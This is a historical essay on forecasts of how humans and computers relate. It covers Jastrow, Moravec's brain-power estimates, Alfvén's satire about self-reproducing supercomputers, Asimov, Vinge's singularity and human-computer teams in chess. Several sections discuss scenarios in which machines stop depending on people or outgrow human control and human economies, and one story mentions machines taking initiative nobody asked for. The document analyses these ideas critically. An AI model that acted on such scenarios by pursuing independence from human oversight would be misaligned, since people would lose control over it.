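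The predicted date was less certain than the trend. At tenfold every eight years, computers would gain a factor of a hundred between 1978 and 1994, so Jastrow's forecast assumes that the machines of 1978 were already within about a hundredfold of the brain. Moravec estimated that they fell short by a factor of a hundred thousand to a million. At the same rate of growth, closing that gap would have taken 40 to 48 years, until some time between 2018 and 2026. Both men expected machines to catch up, but their different starting points put the dates about a generation apart.

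Step 2 is true of brain size but is weaker as a claim about what people can do. On Jastrow's own figures, people with brains of about the present size lived 100,000 years ago, and they had no writing, mathematics or electricity. Their descendants achieved everything since, including the computer, without a larger brain. Jastrow allowed that the brain's organisation might have improved, but most of the change came from language, tools and training, as Engelbart had argued. People can therefore become more capable even if their brains stay the same size. They may still fall behind if the computer is the tool that does most to raise their ability and it improves faster than they can learn to use it.

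### Overtaking people and doing without them

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3, even if they are all correct. A species can depend on a much less intelligent one, as people depend on wheat, without which many would starve. Jastrow himself said that computers relied on people for electricity, spare parts and reproduction, so a computer that surpassed every living physicist could still stop working if nobody replaced a fan.

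Jastrow could answer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to look after itself. Unlike wheat, it might design robots to run the mines, factories and power stations. This is a reasonable answer, and it makes the conclusion more likely. But people would still have to build the first robots and let them take over the equipment, and the machines would need people until the robots could make and repair one another. How long this takes depends on materials, money and human consent as well as on intelligence, and Jastrow's growth figures measure none of these.

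Asked in the interview whether computers would triumph in the end, he said yes, in the sense that mammals had triumphed over the dinosaurs. But mammals had never needed dinosaurs to feed them or help them reproduce, so the dinosaurs' extinction removed a rival. If people died out while computers still depended on them, the computers would fail too.

In the same interview, Jastrow was less certain than his sentence in Time suggests. Asked whether humans would die out like the dodo, he replied that biological and non-biological intelligence might form a symbiotic union, and that people and the silicon brain might go on serving each other's needs. This is very nearly the view he rejected in Time. He expected the first quasi-human machines to resemble someone with a new doctorate, strong but narrow and lacking wisdom, so their human colleagues would still have had plenty to contribute.

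It is also unclear what he meant by "very long". The essay estimates from the history of life that a new species will take about a million years to evolve, and the interview looks ahead to the thirtieth and fortieth centuries and to the billions of years before the sun dies. A partnership of 10,000 years would be brief on that scale, at one per cent of the million years. Kemeny's practical proposals extended only to 1990 or a few decades beyond. If the partnership lasted for hundreds of human generations and then ended, both men could be right, except that Kemeny would be wrong to call it the ultimate relation between the two species.

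Another possible outcome lies between permanent partnership and replacement. Marvin Minsky, quoted in the 1968 Harvard Crimson article, did not claim to know whether people could keep some control over intellectually superior machines, but he thought the mere presence of such machines would utterly change what people do and hope for. If he was right, the relationship would become very different from the one Kemeny hoped for, even if the machines depended on electricians and engineers indefinitely.

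### Whether the history of life points towards silicon

Jastrow's million-year figure came from an argument that he developed at book length in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981). He held that the higher animals show a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence", and that if the past is any guide, people will have a more intelligent successor, probably made of silicon. Size had been the main thing preventing computers from matching the brain, and silicon chips were removing this obstacle. A vacuum-tube machine would have had to be several times larger than New York to equal even an australopithecine, a small-brained early relative of humans.

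A palaeontologist who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books of April 15, 1982, denied that life shows any such trend. Most multicellular animals are insects, which have flourished for a very long time without becoming more intelligent. Bacteria and blue-green algae were the only life on Earth for five-sixths of the history of life, and their appearance changed little over those three billion years. Jastrow called this a period of invisible progress. The reviewer compared life to a bush with millions of branches, on which the path to human beings is no more the main stem than the path to aardvarks or anchovies.

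Jastrow could reply that he was interested only in the most intelligent animals at each date, and that these did become more intelligent. The review's discussion of body size, which also tends to increase, offers an answer. In the most careful study the reviewer knew of, about one in six lineages of fossil clams grew larger, the rest stayed the same size, and none shrank. Recent work suggested that pure chance could produce such a pattern if the ancestors were small. Animals that start near the smallest workable size can become much larger but not much smaller, so random changes will produce some large ones even if size brings no advantage. The same could be true of intelligence, in which case a rising maximum would not be evidence of a force that must continue beyond human beings.

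The reviewer also objected to extending the trend to machines, even if it existed, because biological evolution works through reproduction and natural selection, and "Computers do not breed." Butler had anticipated this objection in 1863, when he argued that people's choices among machines take the place of natural selection. But if buyers do the selecting, machines will evolve towards whatever buyers want, which may be greater intelligence or may be cheap calculators with no prospect of succeeding mankind. The reviewer had seen a calculator in a Fifth Avenue shop window for ten dollars that did the work of a machine that had cost 400 dollars ten years earlier.

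These objections refute the fossil evidence but not Jastrow's forecast about computers. The reviewer found that part of the book "conceivably correct in outline" and called silicon chips "the agents of our future irrelevance". The reviewer agreed with Jastrow that wit and insight might require only vastly more circuits and connections between them, but doubted that the change would have to be gradual. Just as water at 50 degrees is not half boiling, a system may absorb many small additions before one of them transforms it.

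Rejecting the biological trend may imply a shorter partnership. Jastrow based his figure of a million years on the pace at which new species had evolved. If the move from brains to computers is a break with that history, as the reviewer preferred to think, there is no reason to expect it to keep the same pace, and the only guide left is the growth of computing, which Jastrow measured in decades. However, insects and bacteria show that less intelligent forms of life can survive in enormous numbers after more intelligent ones appear. People might survive too, but that would not show that the machines still needed them.

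### Alfvén's story of how machines stop needing people

Jastrow never explained how computers would come to manage their own repair and reproduction. Twelve years earlier, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who later won a Nobel Prize, had imagined how this might happen. He wrote *The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966) under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson. Its narrator is a future historian who regards computers as the purpose of evolution and people as the long detour nature had to take to produce them. A satirical story is not evidence about what machines will do, but it can set out a sequence of events in enough detail for a reader to see what each one requires.

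Alfvén's historian calls the time since the first computer the "symbiotic age", in which people and computers adapted to each other. As the machines became more useful, people maintained them more carefully, and the number of machines grew. People also came to need the computers' speed, which the historian illustrates with weather forecasting. Before computers, the calculations for a three-day forecast took more than three days, so the forecast was useless by the time it was ready. The historian sees the same difficulty in organising a society that keeps changing. By the time people have studied it and agreed on a reform, new inventions have made the reform obsolete, and only computers are fast enough to keep up. Jastrow later described Kemeny as holding a similar view, that people and computers need each other.

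Automation then eliminates the jobs of factory and clerical workers, followed by those of intellectuals, and then those of managers and governments. The growing number of computers creates more work for programmers and maintenance staff. Eventually only these two groups and the experts in reorganisation have jobs. With no one else's job left to abolish, the experts fight one another for control of the central computers. The fighting may last less than a second, but it brings down the whole network. Most of the population dies, and many of the survivors' computers can be repaired.

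The rebuilt society has too few people to service its machines, so it automates maintenance. A unit attached to each computer finds faults and orders new parts from the factory, and other machines deliver them. This turns out to be easier than anyone expected, and people wonder why nobody had done it before. It seems that somebody had proposed it long before the disaster, but that a group of bureaucrats had blocked the plan because running the maintenance service gave them control of the computers.

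Making new computers is the last task for which the machines need people. The new society fears that the engineers who do this work might panic, go on strike or use their position to seize power. It first builds especially elaborate computers that can produce ordinary ones, but people still have to produce the elaborate ones. A repair unit needs only a supply of parts, but a machine that replaces the engineers altogether must be able to make another machine as complex as itself. The designers finally link about a hundred of their most advanced computers into a "supercomputer", which controls the mines, the factories and the transport between them. It produces a hundred new computers and links them into a second supercomputer, which can do the same. The historian says this made the machines "independent of symbiosis".

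In Alfvén's story, society removes engineers from these jobs out of distrust, because they are indispensable and anyone indispensable can threaten to stop work. Nobody claims that they make computers badly or cost too much. This weakens the idea that mutual need would hold the partnership together, since the need itself gives people a motive to end it. The historian's remedy also has a weakness. "Computers never panic," the historian observes, but a design fault shared by every supercomputer could stop them all at once, and there might be no engineers left who knew how to restart them. A society that worried about this would have a reason to keep some people trained, even if they occasionally went on strike.

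The story also distinguishes intelligence from independence more clearly than Jastrow did. Early computers calculate far faster than any brain but are otherwise inferior to a dog, which can follow a trail and tell one smell from another. People are better at programming problems and assessing the results, which is close to the role that Licklider gave them. Neurophysiologists later discover the brain circuits that underlie judgement and initiative, and engineers copy them into computers. But a computer with too many of these circuits tends to abandon a calculation halfway through or start one that nobody asked for, so the historian advises leaving them out of machines that run important parts of society, since those machines don't need initiative. The supercomputers match the brain in complexity and surpass it in what the historian calls the capacity for thought, but they become independent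 of people because they can turn ore into new computers.

The historian describes all this while the symbiotic age is only now ending, and reserves the name "computer age" for the period about to begin. Computers can therefore already reproduce themselves while people and machines still live together, and the partnership has continued even though the machines no longer need it.

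## 1976 to 1993: why the human share might shrink, and the case that it would not

Alfvén described machines that no longer needed people, and Jastrow expected machines to match the brain in the 1990s, but neither worked out how far the computers of the day fell short, as Hans Moravec tried to do. At Stanford University in the 1970s, Moravec was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. Some of his best ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that computers saw badly mainly because they were too slow.

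### How far computers were from human vision

Moravec compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in artificial intelligence research. His unit for the comparison was one simple operation on a million-pixel picture. For example, a program can make edges stand out by subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding points from the brightness of each point. Nerve cells near the retina do this kind of work.

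Moravec treated each image as a million pixels because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which gives 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels. An efficient program on a PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so the computer was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec divided this by about ten, because a computer can skip operations that a particular picture does not need, and rounded the result to 100,000.

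He checked this against an estimate for the whole brain. If 40 billion nerve cells can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain can make 40 trillion changes a second. He put this at about a million times the power of a PDP-10. The estimates agree fairly well, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. But he assumed that the cortex works much like the retina and that a nerve cell is a simple switch, and he admitted that there was little data.

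Other researchers disagreed widely about the size of the gap. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), describes an August 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's later estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than people generally believed, which might put computers behind by a factor of ten billion. If the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, as Moravec said it had since the 1950s, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50.

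A fast computer also needs the right program. Moravec thought that speed would help programmers find it, and he compared the problem to flight. Inventors struggled for years with weak engines, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can then improve the design by trial and error. His trouble with the vehicle shows that slow computers held research back, but not that fast ones would be enough.

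He argued from evolution that the programming would not be impossibly hard. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with a simple net of nerves and no brain. Yet in one film, an octopus probed a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, retreated to its lair several times, and finally came out and pulled the cork. If intelligence arose separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, it probably doesn't depend on a very unlikely accident. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is too intricate to build, but not to the claim that understanding requires a living body, because every animal in the comparison has one.

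### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play checkers well than to give it a small child's ability to see and move. Roboticists call this "Moravec's paradox". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced the discovery to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers. Programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 two computers built at Carnegie Mellon University ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

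Moravec attributed the difference to the age of the skills. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain had become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people seemed good at it only because they had no competition. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 decimal places, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion places. Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

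In the short run, this is a strong case for partnership, because the chess computer and the person who types in its moves each supply something the other lacks. Moravec thought machine calculation was improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold gap would take forty years to close, so people could expect to be needed until about 2031.

Moravec's explanation of the paradox counts against a permanent partnership, because it attributes the human lead to a head start. Evolution had more time to improve sight than algebra, but nothing in the explanation implies that sight uses a principle engineers cannot copy, and computers were improving far faster than nervous systems.

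The paradox also supports Simon's view that people would lose their mental advantage before their physical one. But common sense is an old skill too, and programs lacked it. Moravec observed that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. A person can catch that mistake without any physical skill, so some work of judgment is hard to automate, as seeing and moving are.

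### Moravec's dates and what happened

In 1978 a million dollars could buy about a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so the same money would buy the power of a million such computers by the late 1980s. He thought that was enough to match a person. If programs improved as quickly, he expected machines that thought as well as people to begin appearing at about the same time. In a companion essay he was more cautious, predicting that the necessary power would be affordable only at the end of the century. He guessed from the pace of evolution that truly smart machines would arrive by 2010.

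Nothing of the kind appeared in the 1980s. Moravec wrote in 1991 that the computers in the best robots were just powerful enough to simulate the nervous system of an insect. By his later figures, he had overestimated how fast computers would improve and underestimated the computing power needed to match the brain. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, computer capacity doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, or about a hundredfold in ten years, a tenth of what he had predicted. His 1978 estimate for the brain, a million PDP-10s, would have executed a trillion instructions a second. He raised the estimate to ten trillion operations a second in 1991 and a hundred trillion instructions a second in 1998.

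Robotics researchers did not get even the hundredfold gain in speed. Moravec recalled in *Rise of the Robots* that the computers controlling robots had stayed at about a million instructions a second through the 1970s and 1980s. They did become smaller, and their cost fell from many millions of dollars to a few thousand.

The 1998 paper predicted that a computer that could execute a hundred trillion instructions a second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The forecast was close. In 2025, a gaming graphics card with a list price of about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, could do around a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is rough because a graphics card reaches that speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once.

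Moravec also expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough to imitate a person around 2008, but he doubted that anyone would use one that way. He asked why anybody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available at little cost. People could therefore keep a job after a machine became able to do it, until the machine cost less than they did.

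He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that he would be proved wrong if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain and robots still could not master some human or animal skill, because brains must then have an ability that computers lack. He had expected robots to be dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010. In 2026 people still did most of that work, several years into the decade when, by his estimate, hardware would be sufficient. This counts against his timetable, but less against his view that insufficient computing power held robots back, since a supporter can reply that the brain needs more than a hundred trillion instructions a second. That reply is hard to rule out because the estimate had already risen a hundredfold in twenty years, but each further increase would make the theory harder to test.

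### Why a mixed society might favour machines

Moravec's second argument, about the mixed societies he expected in space, holds even if machines only match people. The people would need air, pressure, gravity and protection from radiation, while the machines could work in a vacuum under unfiltered sunlight. He pointed out that the Apollo programme had put people on the moon for 40 billion dollars, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because a Viking lander could do much less than an astronaut, but most of the extra money did go on needs that machines do not have.

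A society that spends less on keeping people alive can spend more on building factories. Suppose a group of robots and factories could grow by 20 per cent a year if it reinvested its whole surplus. If people consume three-quarters of that surplus, it grows by only 5 per cent. Their consumption benefits them but slows the machines' growth, which is what Moravec meant by calling people a "parasitic drag".

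Suppose two economies exist side by side. One has many people and grows at 5 per cent a year. The other is nearly all machines, grows at 20 per cent, and begins with 1 per cent of the total. After *t* years their sizes are 99 × 1.05^*t* and 1.20^*t*, and they are equal when *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34 years.

| Years | Human-heavy economy | Machine-heavy economy | Human-heavy share of total |
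|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 161 | 6 | 96% |
| 20 | 263 | 38 | 87% |
| 34 | 520 | 492 | 51% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 9,100 | 11% |
| 70 | 3,012 | 348,889 | 0.9% |

For the first twenty years, an observer might see little reason for concern. After seventy years, the human-heavy economy is thirty times its original size but makes up less than 1% of the total. This can happen without anyone in it becoming poorer, and its population may have grown.

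The date depends far more on the difference between the growth rates than on the starting sizes. If the machine-heavy economy begins with a ten-thousandth of the total, it still catches up in 69 years. If it begins with 1 per cent but grows at only 6 per cent a year, it takes about 485 years.

The argument assumes that machines can build more machines without waiting for people. But suppose every machine needs occasional human attention, and one person can look after at most 1,000. In a settlement of 100 people and 100 machines, where the machines double every ten years, the machines reach the limit of 100,000 after about a century. After that, they can multiply only as fast as the human population grows or people learn to look after more of them. Because people are now the scarce resource, a society that got rid of them to save money would stop growing. Whether people slow growth therefore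 depends on whether the machines still need them, which is what Kemeny and Jastrow disagreed about.

Moravec also assumes free competition, in which the faster economy can obtain energy, metal and room to expand, and no government stops it or taxes away its surplus. People might reasonably prefer 5 per cent growth and living well, since an economy exists partly to support them. Moravec replied that a society could not safely make that choice. If the United States alone halted technological development, he wrote, it would soon succumb to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners.

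This shows why a country might feel forced to automate, but not that the slower economy must disappear. To harm the people in it, the faster economy would have to take something they need or outbid them for it, which is less likely while the machines are expanding into empty space than if both economies are competing for the same land and electricity. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec himself pictured a fairly gentle outcome, in which production would move out into the solar system and people would keep the Earth as a nature preserve subsidised from space. They could live there comfortably, but if they gave the machines nothing in return, they would be dependents rather than partners.

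### Asimov and two kinds of intelligence

Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, argued both sides. The science site Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov* reprints two of his essays in translation. In the earlier one he saw no upper limit to a computer's intelligence. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so a brain 15 kilometres across would need two and a half minutes to send a message across it. Signals travel so much faster in a computer that a machine 600 kilometres wide could still respond as quickly as a person. He also argued that a genius's brain contains only atoms in a particular arrangement, so a suitable arrangement of atoms in a computer should do as well, and computers might then take our place.

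Asimov reached a very different conclusion after personal computers became common. He compared the computer to the abacus and the multiplication table, which help people find an answer that the question already contains. People contribute imagination, intuition and the ability to draw sound conclusions from partial information. He wrote good sentences almost without thinking about grammar, but he could not program a computer to do the same because he had no idea how he did it. He conceded that computers might one day have all the skills of the brain, though not in the foreseeable future. But he asked why anyone would want to build a computer to do what people already do well, just as nobody would train a child from birth to do the work of a simple calculator. He therefore expected people and computers to remain different forms of intelligence that achieve more together than either could alone.

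Parts of this case are weak. The rules of checkers contain every winning game, just as a multiplication problem contains its answer, but Samuel's program still beat him. Asimov's point about his own writing was strong as long as programmers had to write out every rule, but programs can also learn from examples. Moravec's 1998 paper describes Sphinx II, a speech-recognition program demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1992. The program learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, none of whom had to explain how people recognise a word.

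The best version of Asimov's case relies on the differences between people and computers without claiming that people will always be ahead. A puzzle discussed by MIT Technology Review shows how large these differences can be. In the Game of 15, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, every line of three adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. People find tic-tac-toe much easier because they can see the lines. Programmers usually have a computer play both games in much the same way, by searching through the possible moves.

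Two players that work so differently are likely to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's errors even if one is better overall. Asimov said that people are good at noticing when an answer looks wrong. An accountant who needs a computer to add up ten thousand invoices may still see at once that a corner shop did not sell four million dollars' worth of milk. If manufacturers also design computers to supply what people lack, the difference will last because nobody has a reason to remove it. The partnership would then survive large improvements in the machines.

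The benefit of having a person check the computer would not last through every improvement in the computer, however. Suppose that a person checks 1,000 answers, notices half of the wrong ones, and mistakenly objects to one in a hundred of the right ones. If 100 answers are wrong, the person catches 50 and raises nine false alarms. If only two are wrong, the person catches one and raises about ten false alarms. The person still differs from the computer as much as before, but the checking may now cause more trouble than it saves.

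Employers may also build a machine to do what people do well, which Asimov questioned, because it could cost less than wages. Farmers replaced horses with tractors even though the two differ in kind. Asimov's partnership therefore lasts only where the difference between people and machines remains useful and worth paying for, and he gave no reason to expect this of every kind of work.

### Vinge's amplified people

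Moravec and Asimov both treated the person and the machine as separate. Vinge thought the two might combine to produce something more intelligent than any human. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, after which progress would be too fast for people to control or predict. It might come from artificial intelligence, from large computer networks that became superhumanly intelligent together with their users, or from interfaces that linked a person and a computer so closely that the pair counted as superhuman. He called work on such networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification".

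Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superior intelligence than building artificial intelligence, because people are already intelligent. Engineers could add to human abilities without first working out what they are and rebuilding them. He believed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. This suggests that the partnership could itself become the superior intelligence, rather than staying as it is or giving way to independent machines.

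Vinge's proposals were fairly practical. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers, since computers already beat almost everyone and nobody had done much to test how well a person could play with one. Artists could combine their taste with a computer's ability to generate images. Users could guide decision-making software as much as it informed them. A direct link to the brain that carried only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely, and nobody yet knew enough about the visual system to do that. He still listed intelligence amplification among the possible paths in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

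Moravec's growth argument applies within such a pair. Suppose the brain and the computer contribute equally at first, and the computer's contribution doubles every two years while the brain's stays the same. After twenty years, the brain supplies one part in 1,025. That small part could still be essential, for example if the person chooses the goals. But the pair would be superhuman almost entirely because of the computer, which raises the question of what would be lost if the computer worked alone.

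Moravec thought that putting a human brain into a manufactured body would not help for long, because the brain's intelligence would remain limited. He proposed replacing the brain itself. A robot surgeon would study about a hundred nerve cells at a time and write a program that imitated them. The patient, still awake, would press a button to switch between the cells and the program and check that nothing felt different. The surgeon would then remove the cells and move on to the next group, until the whole mind ran on a computer. If this worked, the person would survive and could keep up with machines, but the partnership would end because humans and machines would no longer be different kinds of organism.

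Vinge cited the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that living things began as an adjunct to a more primitive form of life based on growing crystals. He meant this as a sign that new life can grow out of old. But it raises a similar worry, because if the speculation is right, the adjunct flourished and its original partner disappeared.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than artificial intelligence, but he admitted that he could not show this. One of his informal reviewers said that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a machine built from scratch might lack this tendency and turn out to be kinder. An amplified person would still have human motives and much more power to act on them, which is a problem for anyone who wants people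 to stay in charge because they trust those motives.

Vinge also did not think that governments could prevent any of this by agreeing to hold back. Like Moravec, he believed that every advance in automation brought such a large economic or military advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. He doubted that amplified people would remain recognisably human. If minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech, and could copy and merge parts of themselves, it would no longer be clear where one person ended and another began. Even a single mind that kept growing might eventually feel little sympathy for the person it had once been, and presumably no more for people who had never been amplified.

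## 1997 to 2026: whether people still improve the machine's thinking

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. Five years later the Russian grandmaster Garry Kasparov arranged a match between such teams, and chess now has the longest record of people and computers thinking together. Chess is a good test of the partnership Licklider had in mind because a chess program hardly needs anyone to see or move for it, so whatever a person adds has to come from judgment.

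In twelve years, chess computers went from far weaker than the world champion to slightly stronger. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he played 32 of them at once in 1985 and beat them all. He narrowly defeated IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996. IBM then doubled its processing power, and he lost the 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½. By 2010, a 50-dollar program on a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters.

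The gap between chess programs, or engines, and the best human players has kept growing. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts engines at about 3600 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The best people are near 2850. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. For a gap of 750 points, that is about one draw in 38 games and no wins. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. But The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, by 14 to 2 in fast games that it started without one of its knights.

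These results don't show whether a person can still help an engine. A weaker player may notice something a stronger one overlooks, and for some years after Deep Blue, people did notice things that engines missed.

### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

Kasparov took the idea for his experiment from Moravec's paradox. He reasoned that if computers are strong where people are weak, the two should play better together. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each played with a computer beside the board, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. The computers checked the players' candidate moves for tactical mistakes, which left the players more time to plan.

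A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers they tied 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to establish this, but it makes sense, since two players who both have a computer should calculate tactics about equally well. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either player-computer pair was better than its computer.

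A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess allowed that comparison. The organisers called it "freestyle" because anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest machines. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player using a fairly weak laptop.

The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers. They beat grandmasters who understood chess much better and rivals with more computing power. Kasparov thought they won through their skill at getting their computers to look very deeply into particular positions, and he concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the person or the computer. A single tournament is slim evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that the most useful human skill had already shifted from playing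 chess to deciding what the engine should examine.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, later compared the quality of the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 850 performances from the eight main freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Regan analysed the games with a later engine, Stockfish 4. He measured how often each competitor chose the engine's preferred move and how much worse its other moves were by the engine's evaluation.

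Freestyle teams had 85 of the top 100 performances when ranked by agreement with Stockfish, but just under half when ranked by the size of their errors, whether or not Regan adjusted the errors for how far ahead one side was. The results may differ because agreeing with Stockfish is not quite the same as playing well. A team that compares several engines and plays the move most of them recommend will probably agree with another engine too. The size of the errors seems a better guide to strength.

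Teams nevertheless did better than engines in the tournaments themselves. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) attributes much of this to preparation. The teams' advantage was larger when everyone played everyone else than when they learned of their next opponent at short notice. A team that knew which engine it would face could choose an opening that the engine handled badly, and an average over all moves may not show much of this benefit.

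### A small advantage in 2014

Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, directed the best-documented contest between human-computer teams and engines. Thirty invited competitors played one another online from February to April 2014. Each had 90 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could choose to take part in the game or let an engine play automatically.

After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played engines 96 times, winning 24 games, losing 13 and drawing 59, for a score of 53½ to 42½. This overstates their advantage a little, because they had White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. They scored about 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54 per cent, an advantage of some 30 Elo points.

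Even this could be luck. If the two sides were equally strong, 37 decisive games would split 24–13 or more unevenly about one time in ten. The computers were also unequal. Some teams ran several machines at once, which made their human members look more useful than they were. But a private engine called Cryptic, running on very powerful hardware, won four games against teams, lost four and drew 22. If those 30 games are representative, better hardware could already make up for not having a person.

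Nickel also described how people compared engines that disagreed, chose between moves that the engines rated equally, decided which lines to analyze for longer, and applied general knowledge of a type of position. This work took time that an engine playing alone did not lose, and people also entered wrong moves and misread the analysis. An unattended engine could calculate without interruption during its opponent's turn and often had its reply ready.

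One game from round nine shows how a person could help an engine and how easily they could miss the chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won by checking with his queen. His engines rated the position after the check as a draw, so he exchanged queens instead and reached an equal ending. The check works because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three. But when the testers entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

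Günes only had to suspect that the check was worth a closer look, and the engine would have worked out the sacrifice for him. Instead, he trusted its first estimate. His opponent said after the game that he had noticed the strength of the check on his own screen.

The English player Anson Williams and his team of helpers won the Freestyle Battle 2014, a chess tournament, with 20½ points from 29 games, a point ahead of the next competitor (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In a similar event in 2017, an engine came first and the best team was third.

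### Disagreement about when people stopped helping

In 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others argued that human-computer teams no longer had any major advantage over chess engines and would soon have no significant one. Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a team with the right operator could beat the best computer. That December, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017), a post on the economics blog that Cowen helps to write, declared that the era of the "centaur", or human-computer team, had ended. The post was responding to AlphaZero, a program that had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

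AlphaZero is weak evidence for that date because its developers tested it against another engine rather than a team, and people with access to AlphaZero might still have improved on its play. It did undermine the idea that engines owed their strength to human chess knowledge. Earlier programs judged positions by rules that experts had refined over decades, and AlphaZero used no such rules.

These writers were also talking about different things. In a game lasting an hour or two, a person who thinks for a minute uses up a minute of the team's time. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, so the time a person spends thinking hardly matters, and human thought may remain useful for longer. The date when people stopped helping in one kind of chess may not hold for the other. "Stopped helping" may mean that the average team has no advantage, or that even the best operator in the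 world has none. Kasparov's claim was about a suitable operator, so average results cannot refute it.

Machines have fairly clearly taken over one human task, choosing which chess program to believe when two disagree. Early teams owed much of their success to making this choice well. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says the task stopped being useful for some years because the engines had become so strong. It became useful again once engines worked on quite different principles, but by then a program was making the choice. This fits Jordan's view that engineers can probably automate any task they can describe precisely. Choosing between two engines is easy to describe, and thousands of finished games show which choices worked.

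### Correspondence chess and the rise of the draw

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, so its world championship has in effect become a contest between human-computer teams. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes how the human contribution changed.

Edwards used to win by finding ideas that required looking further ahead than the engines could calculate. In one game, a published opening manual recommended castling, which the engines of the time also favored because it left White a pawn ahead, but it allowed Black to set up a blockade that White could not break. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that seemed at first to lose a piece. He had prepared the move before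 the game, and describes it as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer. In both cases the person suggested a direction and the machine checked the details, much as Licklider had proposed.

This became much harder once engines used neural networks, programs that learn to judge positions from examples. Edwards wrote in 2023 that neural networks had taken over within the previous two years. In his championship final, he won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

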